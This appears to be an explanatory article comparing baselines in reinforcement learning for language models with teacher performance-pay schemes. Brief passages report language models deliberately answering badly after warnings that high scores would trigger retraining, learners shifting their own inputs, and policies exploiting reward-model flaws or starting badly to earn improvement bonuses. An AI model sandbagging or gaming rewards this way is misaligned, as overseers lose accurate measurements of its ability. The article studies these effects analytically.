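λ = ((n − 1)/n) × v / (v + s)

Here, s is the variance of the true success rates across prompts, and v is the variance of the noise in an average of m − 1 responses. In a large batch, 1 − λ is therefore the reliability of a prompt's measured average.

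In a large batch with equal numbers of the easy, medium and hard prompts from the running example, λ would be 46% with two responses per prompt, 22% with four and 11% with eight. Suppose three of the four responses to the medium prompt are correct and the batch average is 0.5. For each correct response, the other three average 0.67, and shrinkage lowers the baseline to 0.63. For the wrong response, the other three average 1, and shrinkage lowers the baseline to 0.89.

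When a response is left out of its own baseline, luck in its score doesn't affect that baseline. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues estimate λ for each prompt using only the other prompts.

The gains in accuracy were close to those the formula implies. Zeng and colleagues estimated true success rates from 128 responses per question, using saved versions of the open model Qwen3-4B. Compared with an ordinary leave-one-out average, shrinkage cut the baseline's squared error by 39.4% with two responses, 25.1% with four and 13.4% with eight. The gradient improved less, because most of its noise comes from the sampled responses rather than the baseline. Its squared distance from a very precise estimate fell by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7% respectively.

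They then trained a small Qwen model on school arithmetic with five random seeds. Shrinkage gave the highest accuracy at every group size, though the best alternative varied with group size.

| Responses per prompt | Shrinkage baseline | Best of five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 58.3% |

The method also worked with a reward model trained on human preferences, raising win rates on three benchmarks from 55.3% to 56.7%, 5.6% to 7.4% and 20.2% to 23.4%. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores could distort an average across prompts, but they also make prompts look more different from one another. This increases s and reduces λ, so the method relies more on each prompt's own responses.

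*Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same baseline to train image generators. It assumes that the prompts' true average rewards follow a bell curve, and that individual rewards vary around each prompt's average. Under these assumptions, the best estimate of a prompt's true average is the same weighted mean that statisticians use for teachers.

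But schools and developers apply the formula to different quantities. A school district shrinks the rating, so an excellent teacher with few pupils loses part of the credit. Zeng and colleagues shrink the baseline and do not change the reward. This makes the baseline too low on easy prompts and too high on hard ones, but it does not change the incentive to improve.

### Do correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit?

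Ordinary group baselines also have a systematic error. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, since the other groups provide no learning signal. They prove that in the mixed groups the average reward overstates the policy's success rate on prompts it usually fails and understates it on prompts it usually solves.

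The reason is selection. On the hard prompt, the policy succeeds 5% of the time, but a mixed group of eight includes at least one correct answer, so its measured success rate is at least 12.5% and averages 14.9%. A correct answer would gain 0.95 over an exact baseline, but its average gain over the group's own success rate is 0.83. Similarly, a wrong answer on the easy prompt loses 0.83 on average instead of 0.95.

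Yang and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it does not support their conclusion that training can learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much. The gain is 0.83 instead of 0.95 only because each response counts toward its own group's average, which harmlessly shrinks the gain by an eighth. A correct answer to the medium prompt also loses about an eighth, from 0.50 to 0.44.

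Wrong answers to the hard prompt follow the same pattern. They lose 0.145 in mixed groups, instead of the exact 0.05, and nothing in silent groups, so the average over all groups is again seven-eighths of the exact figure. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the group average is unbiased when every group is included.

Discarding silent groups and drawing new prompts in their place, as DAPO does, doesn't change this balance either. The hard prompt passes the filter only 34% of the time, but when it does, its average push (before any division by the spread) is about three times as large. If the program instead kept sampling the same prompt until it got a mixed group, hard and easy prompts would have more influence relative to medium ones.

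The theorem is also compatible with the earlier finding that dividing by the spread gives hard prompts extra weight, because the two use different comparisons. The table shows the average credit for a correct answer in a mixed group of eight.

| Method and prompt | With exact success rate | With group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, hard prompt | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Subtract the mean, medium prompt | 0.50 | 0.44 |
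| Also divide by the spread, hard prompt | 4.36 | 2.35 |
| Also divide by the spread, medium prompt | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Without the division, a correct answer to the hard prompt gets 1.9 times as much credit as one to the medium prompt, whether or not the baseline is exact. With the division, the ratio is 2.5 in groups of eight and 4.4 with exact success rates. So dividing by the spread favours the hard prompt, but less than it would in very large groups, because mixed groups on the hard prompt have a larger spread than its true success rate implies, and dividing by a larger spread gives less credit. Yang and colleagues also prove this for prompts with success rates below 1/G.

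The proposed correction uses success rates from earlier batches to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Giving hard prompts more weight may well be a good choice, but the results do not show that it works by removing a bias.

### Many small updates and one decision

If a group baseline is 0.2 too high by chance, the policy may take a poor step. The next time the prompt is used, the baseline is computed from new responses, and its error is independent of the last one. Over thousands of updates these errors largely cancel, and their lasting effect is slower and less stable training.

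A one-time decision about a teacher, such as dismissal, may rest on a single year's noise. If the invented district dismissed every teacher with a measured rating below −4, about 5% of perfectly average teachers with 24 pupils would lose their jobs each year. Good and bad luck would tend to even out in bonuses earned over a whole career, but a dismissed teacher has no later years to make up for an unlucky one.

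Noise in a baseline does not cancel out when a developer uses the baseline to choose prompts. If a developer samples eight answers per prompt and permanently drops every prompt with eight correct answers, this removes 17% of the prompts that the policy really solves only 80% of the time. Dropping every prompt with eight wrong answers removes 43% of those it really solves 10% of the time. Later samples cannot correct these mistakes unless the developer retests the dropped prompts.

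The same problem affects claims about which prompts improved most. In their study of contrastive rewards, Shen and colleagues split prompts into two groups by the average reward of the starting model's stored responses. Comparing rewards before and after training, they found that contrastive rewards tended to bring larger improvements on the prompts with low starting rewards, and took this as evidence that the method helps most on difficult prompts.

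Some of that difference would appear without any training. A prompt can land in the low group because its stored responses happened to be poor, and fresh responses from the same model would then score better. Suppose the prompts' true average rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the rewards for individual responses to the same prompt. If the stored rewards also serve as the "before" measurement, the low group would appear to improve by 1.1 points more than the high group with one stored response per prompt, and by 0.3 points more with five.

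A comparison with ordinary PPO on the same prompts would control for this effect. Both methods would start from the same stored rewards, so regression to the mean would raise the low group equally under each. Any extra improvement with contrastive rewards would have to come from the training. But Shen and colleagues base their argument on the contrast between the low and high groups, and that contrast does not rule out regression to the mean.

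Even if the contrastive version clearly beat PPO on the low group, that would not show that subtracting the baseline was the cause, because this version also rescaled its rewards in a way that can weaken the KL penalty. A low reward also does not necessarily mean that a prompt is difficult, because Bradley-Terry scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A fairer test would use one set of stored responses to sort the prompts and a new set to measure the starting rewards. Chile's evaluators could have done the same with a second test before choosing the schools.

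## When past performance sets the next baseline

A baseline built from past results moves with effort as well as luck, so a good year can make the next year's target harder to beat. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described this way of setting targets as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise has to weigh the higher reward for doing better now against more ambitious targets later. Economists call it a ratchet effect when the enterprise holds back for this reason.

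Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, gives a simple version of Weitzman's model. A worker earns b for every unit of output above a target, and the target is α times last year's output. The worker chooses each year's output y to maximise

sum over years t of δ^t × [ b(y_t − α y_{t−1}) − C(y_t) ]

where C is the cost of the effort and δ is the value today of a dollar paid next year. One more unit of output raises this year's pay by b. It also raises next year's target by α, which lowers next year's pay by αb, a loss worth δαb today. The net reward for the extra unit is therefore

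b − δαb = b(1 − δα)

With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.8, this is 0.24b. If the bonus is $20 a point, an extra point earns the worker $20 now but raises the next target, which reduces later pay by the equivalent of $15.20 and leaves a net gain of $4.80. If the cost of each additional point rises in proportion to output, the worker will produce 24% as much as under a target that past output does not affect.

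A high target does not reduce effort by itself, because a constant drops out of the worker's choice just as a fixed baseline drops out of training. The worker holds back only because extra output now raises a target that the same worker will face later. In the last year before retirement there is no later target, so the full b applies.

### Who pays for a good year at school?

In a value-added model, a fifth-grader's baseline depends mostly on their fourth-grade score. A good fourth-grade teacher therefore raises the fifth-grade teacher's target. This doesn't raise the fourth-grade teacher's own target the next year, because the new class's baselines come from third-grade scores. A teacher paid only for their own class's results so has little reason to hold scores down.

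When a school keeps the same pupils for several years, its good results can raise its own later targets. North Carolina paid a school growth bonus of $750 per person, or $1,500 if the school also beat a second target set 10% higher. The larger bonus was about 5% of a year's pay for a teacher with 13 years' experience. The state estimated its formula for the targets from 1993 and 1994 scores and left it almost unchanged until 2005, so good results did not make the formula stricter. They raised a school's later targets only through the scores of the pupils who stayed there.

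Extra learning also helps those pupils the following year. If a share γ of an extra point persists, next year's score rises by γ while the target rises by α. The school loses only if α is larger than γ, which could happen if the benefits of one good year fade faster than the lasting differences between pupils. Macartney believes that α was larger in North Carolina. His model then gives the reward for an extra point in a grade with n tested grades still to come at the same school:

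b × [ 1 − δ(α − γ) × (1 + δγ + … + (δγ)^(n−1)) ]

The table shows this reward as a share of b, again with δ = 0.95 and α = 0.8, and with an invented γ of 0.6.

| School's last grade | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 70% | 81% | 100% |
| Sixth | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Eighth | 58% | 60% | 64% |

Macartney tested for a ratchet effect using two predictions, that schools ending at fifth grade have the strongest incentive in every grade and that their lead over the other schools is widest in fifth grade.

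### The North Carolina comparison

Macartney followed pupils' combined reading and mathematics scores from 1994 to 2005. His sample had roughly 849 schools that ended at fifth grade, 104 at sixth and 97 at eighth. The last group was nearly all in small towns and rural areas, so comparing scores directly would mix the effect of the bonus with many other differences between the schools.

He used a triple-difference design to remove them. The first difference is the rise in scores after the reform, which removes anything permanent about a type of school. The second compares this rise between types of school, which removes statewide trends. The third compares the fifth-grade result with the fourth-grade result, which removes trends that affect one type of school as a whole, such as economic change in rural areas. The figures below are in points on the test's scale and are adjusted for characteristics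 of pupils, schools and teachers.

| | Rise in fifth grade | Rise in fourth grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools ending at fifth grade | 8.77 | 7.52 | 1.25 |
| Schools ending at eighth grade | 7.31 | 7.05 | 0.26 |
| Difference | 1.46 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The final gap of 0.99 points is 5.9% of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores. With fewer adjustments, the estimate falls to as little as 4.7%. When Macartney kept only schools whose range of grades never changed, the gap grew to between 8% and 10%. For comparison, he cites earlier estimates that teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation.

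The comparison with schools ending at sixth grade is weaker. The adjusted gap was 3.9% to 5.6%, but it was no longer statistically significant among schools with a stable range of grades, a sample that included only 36 schools ending at sixth grade.

The design assumes that nothing else changed after 1996 in a way that differed both by type of school and by grade. Macartney found no such pattern in parents' education, poverty or class size. When he pretended that the reform had started in a later year, the estimates were smaller.

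Another possible explanation is that a school with six tested grades earned the same bonus as a school with three, so each grade counted for less. This could reduce effort equally in every grade. Because learning carries over, the gap in scores would still grow from third grade to fifth, but by less each year as earlier learning faded. The measured gap instead grew by more each year, from 0.04 points in third grade to 0.47 in fourth and 1.46 in fifth, as the ratchet model predicts. With standard errors of up to half a point, this pattern is only suggestive.

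Principals can also respond without any change in teachers' effort, by moving their best teachers to later grades. To separate this from effort, Macartney looked at teachers who had stayed in the same grade since the reform. They accounted for 0.71 points of a total effect of 1.41 in that sample. He attributes this half and an unknown part of the other half to effort, and concludes that effort probably explains most of the ratchet effect. The share is uncertain because the 0.71 has a standard error of 0.37. The 0.71 may also include some reallocation, since moving a weak teacher out of fifth grade raises the average quality of those who remain even if their effort stays the same.

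### Rising targets do not always discourage effort

A target can rise after a good year without becoming harder to meet. *The Ratchet Effect* studied senior managers using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after good performance, but the managers then rated their next targets as easier, so the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis for these managers. Their targets seem to have risen by less than their expected results, as if α were below γ in the school model.

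Workers who could take another job may also be safer from the ratchet. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, which nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market.

Macartney proposes lowering α until it equals γ. Good teaching then raises later scores by as much as it raises later targets, but the targets account less well for differences between pupils. A district could instead base every target on pupils' scores when they entered the school. Scores from later years would then not affect the targets, but the school would benefit from low scores on the entry test.

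Value-added targets may be better than fixed ones even with a ratchet. In *Incentive Design in Education*, Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2015) estimated that North Carolina's value-added target raised average scores by 75% more than the fixed target under No Child Left Behind, but also left scores 20% more spread out.

### Can a trained model face a ratchet?

With a frozen reference policy, α is zero, because no response from the trained policy can raise the baseline.

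Developers sometimes train in rounds and replace the reference with the newly trained policy after each one. All the progress from one round then goes into the next baseline, which makes α equal to 1. If a policy's success rate on a prompt rises from 50% to 70% in the first round, its later answers have to beat 0.7 instead of 0.5. A worker with δ = 0.95 and α = 1 would keep only 5% of the reward for extra output.

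The policy would have a similar reason to hold back only if later baselines affected its behaviour now. This could happen if the optimiser credited a response with its effect on later baselines, or if the model reasoned about later training and answered badly on purpose.

Standard policy gradients do not give this kind of credit. In the first round, a correct answer has a gain of 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, and the program adjusts their probabilities using only those numbers. Failing on purpose lowers the reward, so training makes it less likely. In the second round, the new baseline of 0.7 applies equally to every response, so it does not change the average update. The same is true of GRPO, where the baseline changes with every group.

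Other training methods can create the missing link. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied algorithms that can change their own future inputs, such as a recommender that alters what its users like. In a toy recommendation task, strong meta-learners, which use an outer learning process to improve an inner one, improved their performance by changing their inputs. Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, also sometimes failed tests designed to detect this behaviour. Both passed when the researchers added a safeguard.

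Suppose a developer runs several training processes for four rounds and keeps the one whose policy beats its previous reference most often. One policy improves from 50% to 70% in the first round and stays there. Another also starts at 50% but improves by five points each round. Both end at 70%, but the developer keeps the slower one because it beat its reference four times instead of once.

A model that reasons about later training would not need such an outer loop. In experiments, some language models deliberately answered badly after reading an explicit warning, in their instructions or documents, that a high score would lead to retraining. To protect a baseline, a model would also have to know that the developer will replace the reference, and to care about the rewards it gets afterward.

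A model would still gain little by delaying an improvement. Weitzman's worker has to put in effort every year to keep output high, whereas a policy usually keeps an improvement in its parameters without further effort. If its success rate goes from 50% to 70%, its gains over all rounds add up to 0.2, whether the improvement comes in the first round or the last. If it then drops back to 50% so that it can improve again, the drop counts as −0.2 and cancels the next gain of 0.2. A model would need some other reason to hold back, such as a preference for its current behaviour.

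### Replaced references and reward hacking

Replacing the reference has a more immediate effect on the KL penalty. The penalty now measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, so each round allows the policy to move further. If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward model and the same β, the policy after n rounds is

π_n(y | x) = π_0(y | x) × exp( n × r(x, y) / β ) / Z_n(x)

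A single round with β divided by n gives the same result. On the hard prompt from the running example, with β = 0.5, the success rate rises from 5% to 28% in the first round, 74% in the second and 96% in the third. This is good if the higher-scoring answers really are better. But if the reward model overrates a bad answer by one point, that answer becomes more common just as fast.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk for image generators. A fixed reference becomes less useful as the trained model moves away from it, so several methods update it. But if the reference follows the model too closely, the model can drift a little further with each update and exploit flaws in the reward. Zhu and colleagues keep the moving reference but add a second KL penalty that ties the model to the original. Together with other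 changes, this reduced reward hacking, as judged by preference measures they had not used in training.

Also updating the reward model can keep hacking from accumulating. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of preference training, with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement. The policies exploited the learned reward models less in later rounds, because those models came closer to the gold standard. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it gave the optimiser less freedom. Restarting stops the repeated multiplication in the formula above, because each policy is only one round away from the base.

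### Baselines within a conversation

Training on conversations can produce a ratchet even if the model isn't scheming. The benefit of a good first answer may appear only several turns later, so training programs often credit early responses with later rewards. If the baseline changes at every turn, doing this can reward a bad first answer.

Suppose a conversation has two turns, and its expected final quality is 0.5 before the model writes anything. A good first answer raises this expectation to 0.6, and a poor one lowers it to 0.2. The second answer brings the final quality to 0.7 in both cases. The second turn therefore earns 0.1 over the updated expectation after the good first answer, and 0.5 after the poor one. If that is the only reward, and the program credits both turns with it, the policy learns to give a poor first answer.

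The remedy is to charge the first turn for the change it causes in the expectation.

| First answer | First-turn gain | Second-turn gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Poor | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 | +0.2 |

The intermediate expectation cancels, so the total is the final quality minus the starting expectation. Both conversations end equally well, so they get the same reward.

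Updating the baseline is also harmless if the program uses the new baseline only to score the second response, which cannot change that baseline. The program can still score the first response by the final quality minus 0.5. The ratchet appears only when the program rewards the first response for the second-turn gain.

This problem matters for training models to correct their own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at mathematics problems. Before training, it solved 52.6% on the first attempt but only 41.4% on the second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A model trained only on whether its final answer is correct tends to make a good first attempt and then hardly change it. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for progress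 between the attempts.

Such a bonus could easily backfire. Suppose a program gives one point for each correct attempt, plus two points for turning a wrong answer into a correct one. Two correct attempts earn two points, while a wrong one followed by a correct one earns three. In an early stage of Kumar and colleagues' training, the policy has little room to get its first attempt wrong for the sake of the bonus, because the program keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. On mathematics, the method improved the change in accuracy between attempts by 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of about 11 to a gain of about 4.

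A developer could remove the incentive to start badly by giving the first turn no credit for later rewards. But if the first response is a useful question to the user, its benefit appears only in the second answer. Scoring the question by itself may therefore discourage it, unless the estimate of expected quality already reflects how much the question will help.

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model sees the image its first draft produces and then revises the code. They describe an optional fixed bonus for any revision that scores higher than the first draft. With a bonus of 0.1, a draft that scores 0.6 and a revision that scores 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.9, while two versions that both score 0.8 would receive only 0.8. One training stage credits both the draft and the revision with the combined reward, so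 the bonus could favour a weaker first draft there. Rewarding only the final version, without the bonus, gives no such incentive. Tang and colleagues got the best performance when the first draft's own score had no weight.

Another of their stages avoids the issue altogether. The model writes one first draft and then eight revisions of it, and the program compares the revisions with each other. Training applies only to the revisions, so the model cannot get a higher reward by writing a worse first draft. First drafts improved during this stage anyway.

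Tang and colleagues also show why improvement between turns is a poor measure by itself. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by 1.5% on the second turn, but it fell by about 1% on charts where the code had run both times. The overall improvement came from repairing programs that had failed to run, and a model with fewer initial failures would have had less to repair.

### Potential-based shaping

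Charging each turn for the change it causes is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, restate the rule. A developer can add an extra reward to each step without changing the best policy if it has the form

F(s, s′) = δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. The potential Φ assigns a number to every situation, and δ is the discount on later rewards. In the two-turn example, δ is 1 and Φ is the expected final quality, which drops to zero when the conversation ends. The first turn gets 0.6 − 0.5 after a good answer. The second gets the actual quality of 0.7 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.6, which gives the 0.1 in the table.

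The potential does not have to be accurate. If a judge wrongly sets the expectation after the good answer at 0.4, the two turns earn −0.1 and +0.3, and the total is still 0.2. But the guarantee depends on several other conditions.

- The formula has to use the same discount as the training. With δ = 0.9, the plain differences in the table are worth 0.19 after a good start and 0.15 after a poor one. With the discount in the formula, both are worth 0.13.
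- The potential has to be zero at the end of every conversation, including one that stops early. Suppose the policy stops after an answer that seems to deserve 0.6 but is really worth 0.3. It should finish with a total of −0.2. If the program omits the final step, the policy keeps a gain of 0.1.
- The number credited on reaching a situation has to be the same number that is subtracted on leaving it. If the program credits the first turn with an expectation of 0.6 and then revises this to 0.4 before scoring the second, the total rises to 0.4.
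- Every reward for progress needs a matching charge for decline. A fixed bonus for each improved draft has none, so a policy can earn more by spreading one improvement over several turns.

Suppose North Carolina had set α at 1 and schools had not discounted later bonuses. By the same cancellation, the yearly gains of a pupil who stayed at one school from third to eighth grade would add up to the eighth-grade score minus the score on entry. An extra point in fifth grade would count only for the part that survived to the end of eighth grade, which is 0.22 points if 60% persists each year. A school ending at fifth grade would get credit for the whole point, including the part that later fades. The ratchet therefore gives the longer school a weaker incentive, which is right if the district cares only about what pupils know when they finish eighth grade, but a distortion if it also values what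 they know along the way.

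## When the baseline is the performance of one's peers

A district can compare teachers with each other in the same year instead of basing each teacher's target on that teacher's own past results. GRPO similarly scores each response against the others in its group.

For ordinary rewards the comparison is harmless, because an answer cannot change the marks of the other answers in its group.

Some newer rewards break this condition. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same answer, which is a drawback when users want several ideas for a story. To counter this, developers have added bonuses for responses that differ from the rest of their group. An unusual answer earns a bonus, but it also raises the bonus of every response it differs from. Those responses' rewards are part of the baseline, so the answer raises its own baseline.

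### How the group average makes rivals of responses

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this changes what the policy learns. On average, training treats a response as if it were worth

its own reward + w × total reward of the other responses in its group

and the weight w depends on the baseline.

| What training uses | Weight w on the other responses' rewards |
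|---|---|
| The true gradient of the group's average reward | +1 |
| A baseline that the response cannot affect | 0 |
| The group average, with G responses | −1/(G − 1) |

The last weight follows from the definition of the gain. A response's leave-one-out gain is its own reward minus the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. If the response raises the others' total by one point, its gain falls by 1/(G − 1), even though the group is better off. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, because the gains in a group always add up to zero and a response can increase its own gain by lowering the others' rewards.

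The effect is strongest with two responses. Suppose the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance), where distance is 0 for two answers with the same meaning and 1 for completely different ones. Two completely different answers, each with a quality of 0.8, get a reward of 2.4 each, while two copies of one such answer get 0.8 each. But in both pairs, each response's reward equals the pair's average, so its gain is zero and the policy gets no credit for producing two different good answers instead of one.

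If the two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one's gain is 0.1 when the distance between them is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1. The diversity bonus therefore pushes the model harder toward the single best answer, especially when the two answers differ most. When Gao and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus from 0.25 to 2, responses from GRPO-trained models became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

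Larger groups help only partly. In a group of G responses, a simple bonus for differences between pairs keeps (G − 2) / (2(G − 1)) of its intended weight, which is a third with four responses and three-sevenths with eight. This fraction never reaches a half, because w approaches 0 rather than +1 in very large groups. Tripling the bonus corrects for this with four responses, as does multiplying it by 7/3 with eight, but no multiplier works with two. If the bonus is multiplied by quality, as in the example, no multiplier corrects it exactly at any group size. Even so, the best setting achieved 96% of the optimum with eight responses in exact calculations.

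### A test on survey answers

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers that people gave in many countries. They asked the open model Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The aim was for the model to pick each option as often as people there do. The reward for an answer was

2 × share of people who chose it − share of the other responses that chose it

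Suppose 60% of people in a country answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". If the model's two responses disagree, "yes" gets a reward of 1.2 and "no" gets 0.8. If they agree, both receive the same penalty, so their gains over the baseline are zero. "Yes" therefore scores higher whenever the rewards differ, and GRPO makes it more likely until the model never says "no". By the paper's formula, GRPO would settle at 80% "yes" with four responses and 73% with eight. A baseline from outside the group would lead to 70%, and only the true gradient leads to 60%.

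The researchers trained the model for 200 steps and then tested it on 510 new questions. They measured error by squaring the difference between the model's share and the human share for each option, then adding up the squares. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Training method | Two responses per question | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Corrected method (Team-GRPO) | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

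With groups of two responses, GRPO left the model two and a half times as far from human opinion as it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Training with a baseline from outside the group gave an error of 0.131, so the group average caused the problem. Dividing by the group's spread did not help.

### Correcting the baseline

Team-GRPO gives a response credit for what it adds to the group:

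credit = G × (group's average reward with the response − average reward without it)

To get the second average, the program recalculates the other responses' rewards without this response in the group. That average is a safe baseline because the response cannot affect it.

Suppose a group has two copies of answer A and one answer B, all with a quality of 0.8, and each response gets a bonus equal to the share of the others that differ from it. The rewards are 1.3, 1.3 and 1.8, averaging 1.47. Without B, the average would be 0.8, so B's credit is three times the difference, or 2.0. Without one copy of A, the average would be 1.8, so each copy's credit is −1.0. The ordinary leave-one-out gains are +0.5 for B and −0.25 for each copy of A, which have the same signs as the credits but are a quarter as large. A difference in quality would count in full under both methods, so the ordinary baseline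 gives variety too little weight compared with quality.

If the bonus comes from comparing pairs of responses, the recalculation needs no more model calls, but a judge that reads the whole group has to make one extra assessment per response. With only two responses, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program has to estimate the missing term. In groups of four or more, the updates also have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of leave-one-out gains.

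The value of the correction depends on how people will use the model. Gao and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests with two responses each, using a reward that multiplied quality by variety. Ten answers from the untrained model included 4.33 distinct ones on average. GRPO reduced this to 2.65 and Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model said 23 in seven of ten answers. But the GRPO model's first answer scored higher for quality than the Team-GRPO model's, at 9.04 against 8.51, so a developer whose users see only one answer might prefer GRPO.

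Competition can be harmless, however. Suppose each response's reward is the share of its group that it beats. The average reward is then one half whatever the policy does, so it can't guide training. But the comparisons between responses still make better answers more likely, which is what the developer wants. Economists have proposed paying teachers on the same principle.

### Paying teachers by their pupils' rank

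In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) propose comparing each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year with the same score. Suppose Melissa scored 35 in third grade and finishes fourth grade ahead of 70% of the pupils who also started at 35. Her teacher earns 70 points. The district adds up the points for the whole class and pays the teacher a fixed amount per point.

Pay for percentile ranks pupils much as student growth percentiles do, but it counts every pupil's rank. A class's median growth percentile, by contrast, may not change when one pupil improves.

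The method uses only the order of the scores, so ten points need not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The district can set a completely new test each year without making its scores comparable with the last one, which makes it harder for teachers to coach pupils on familiar questions. The district also does not have to forecast how much each pupil should learn. The other teachers' results set the standard, so nobody can lobby for an easier target, and the total cost is known in advance.

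But ranks cannot show whether teaching is improving overall. If every class learns more by the same amount, no rank changes, just as GRPO's gains average zero however good the policy becomes. Barlevy and Neal suggest tracking progress with a separate test that has no effect on pay.

### When a contest produces the right effort

Barlevy and Neal prove that under certain conditions this scheme leads teachers to put in the effort that is best for society. The argument is easiest to follow with two teachers who each have one pupil with the same starting score. The teacher whose pupil scores higher wins a prize. If both teachers work equally hard, each has a 50% chance, and a little extra teaching raises that chance at some rate h per point. The district sets

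prize = value to society of one more point / h

An extra point then raises the teacher's expected pay by h × prize, which is exactly what the point is worth to society.

Suppose luck moves each pupil's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, and society values a point at $20. One more point raises the pupil's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, so the prize should be about $709. Help that adds three points then earns the teacher about $60 on average, the same as under the earlier bonus of $20 per point of gain. If the pupil has many rivals, the district splits the prize across all the contests, and the teacher's pay depends on the share the pupil wins.

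The result depends on the contests being fair. If a rival's pupil is expected to finish 20 points ahead, an extra point seldom changes the winner, so it is worth about $7 to the teacher instead of $20. Matching pupils by starting score removes one source of unfairness, but their classmates and resources also have to be similar. The result still holds if teachers differ in ability, as long as they don't know who is better. Barlevy and Neal find that when teachers do know, both strong and weak ones work less than they should, and suggest a larger prize as a partial remedy.

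Luck also has to matter enough. With a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 10, the prize would be only $71. A teacher who gave up would lose an average of $35, which may be too little to make the effort worthwhile. The district also has to know h, which Barlevy and Neal concede is difficult to measure. Finally, the model assumes that a teacher's work affects only that teacher's pupils.

### Does the formula matter in practice?

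Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, compared three formulas for teacher bonuses in 216 rural primary schools in western China. They randomly assigned sixth-grade mathematics teachers to a control group or to bonuses based on the class's average final score, its average gain over the year, or its pay-for-percentile score. In all three bonus groups, a teacher's bonus depended on their rank on that measure among teachers in the same prefecture. The top bonus was one month's salary in some schools and two in others.

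After one year, pay for percentile had raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither of the other formulas had a significant effect, and doubling the bonus made no significant difference. Pay for percentile clearly beat pay for average gains, by 0.147 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.064 over pay for final scores could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the way a district combines pupils' scores matters, but because all three formulas ranked teachers, it doesn't show whether ranking works better than fixed targets.

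Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, made that second comparison in 180 Tanzanian schools. A third of the schools had no bonuses and a third had pay for percentile. In the rest, teachers earned money for each skill a pupil mastered, from recognising letters and numbers to division. Each skill had its own budget, which was divided by the number of pupils who passed, so teachers earned more per pupil for harder skills. A third-grader who could multiply earned the teacher $1.74, against $0.33 for one who could add. Both schemes cost about $3 per pupil in bonuses. The table shows their effects after two years, in standard deviations.

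| Test | Pay for percentile | Pay for skills mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Test that determined bonuses | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Separate research test | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.095 |

The simpler scheme did at least as well, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level on either test. It was also cheaper to run, because it needed only one test a year and no records linking a pupil's results over time. Mbiti and colleagues had expected the simpler scheme to do worse, based on their theoretical model. They had also expected pay for skills to favour pupils in the middle, but both schemes helped pupils at all starting levels about equally. The several pass marks were spread across the range of ability, so most pupils were probably close to one of them.

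Confusion does not explain the result, since over 90% of teachers under pay for percentile correctly answered a question about how it worked. But they expected bonuses 18% lower than the other group did, perhaps because teachers find it hard to predict how their pupils will rank against pupils they don't know. The contests were also less fair than the theory requires. First-graders had no earlier scores, so the researchers grouped them by their school's past average. About a fifth of all pupils went into a group for those of unknown ability.

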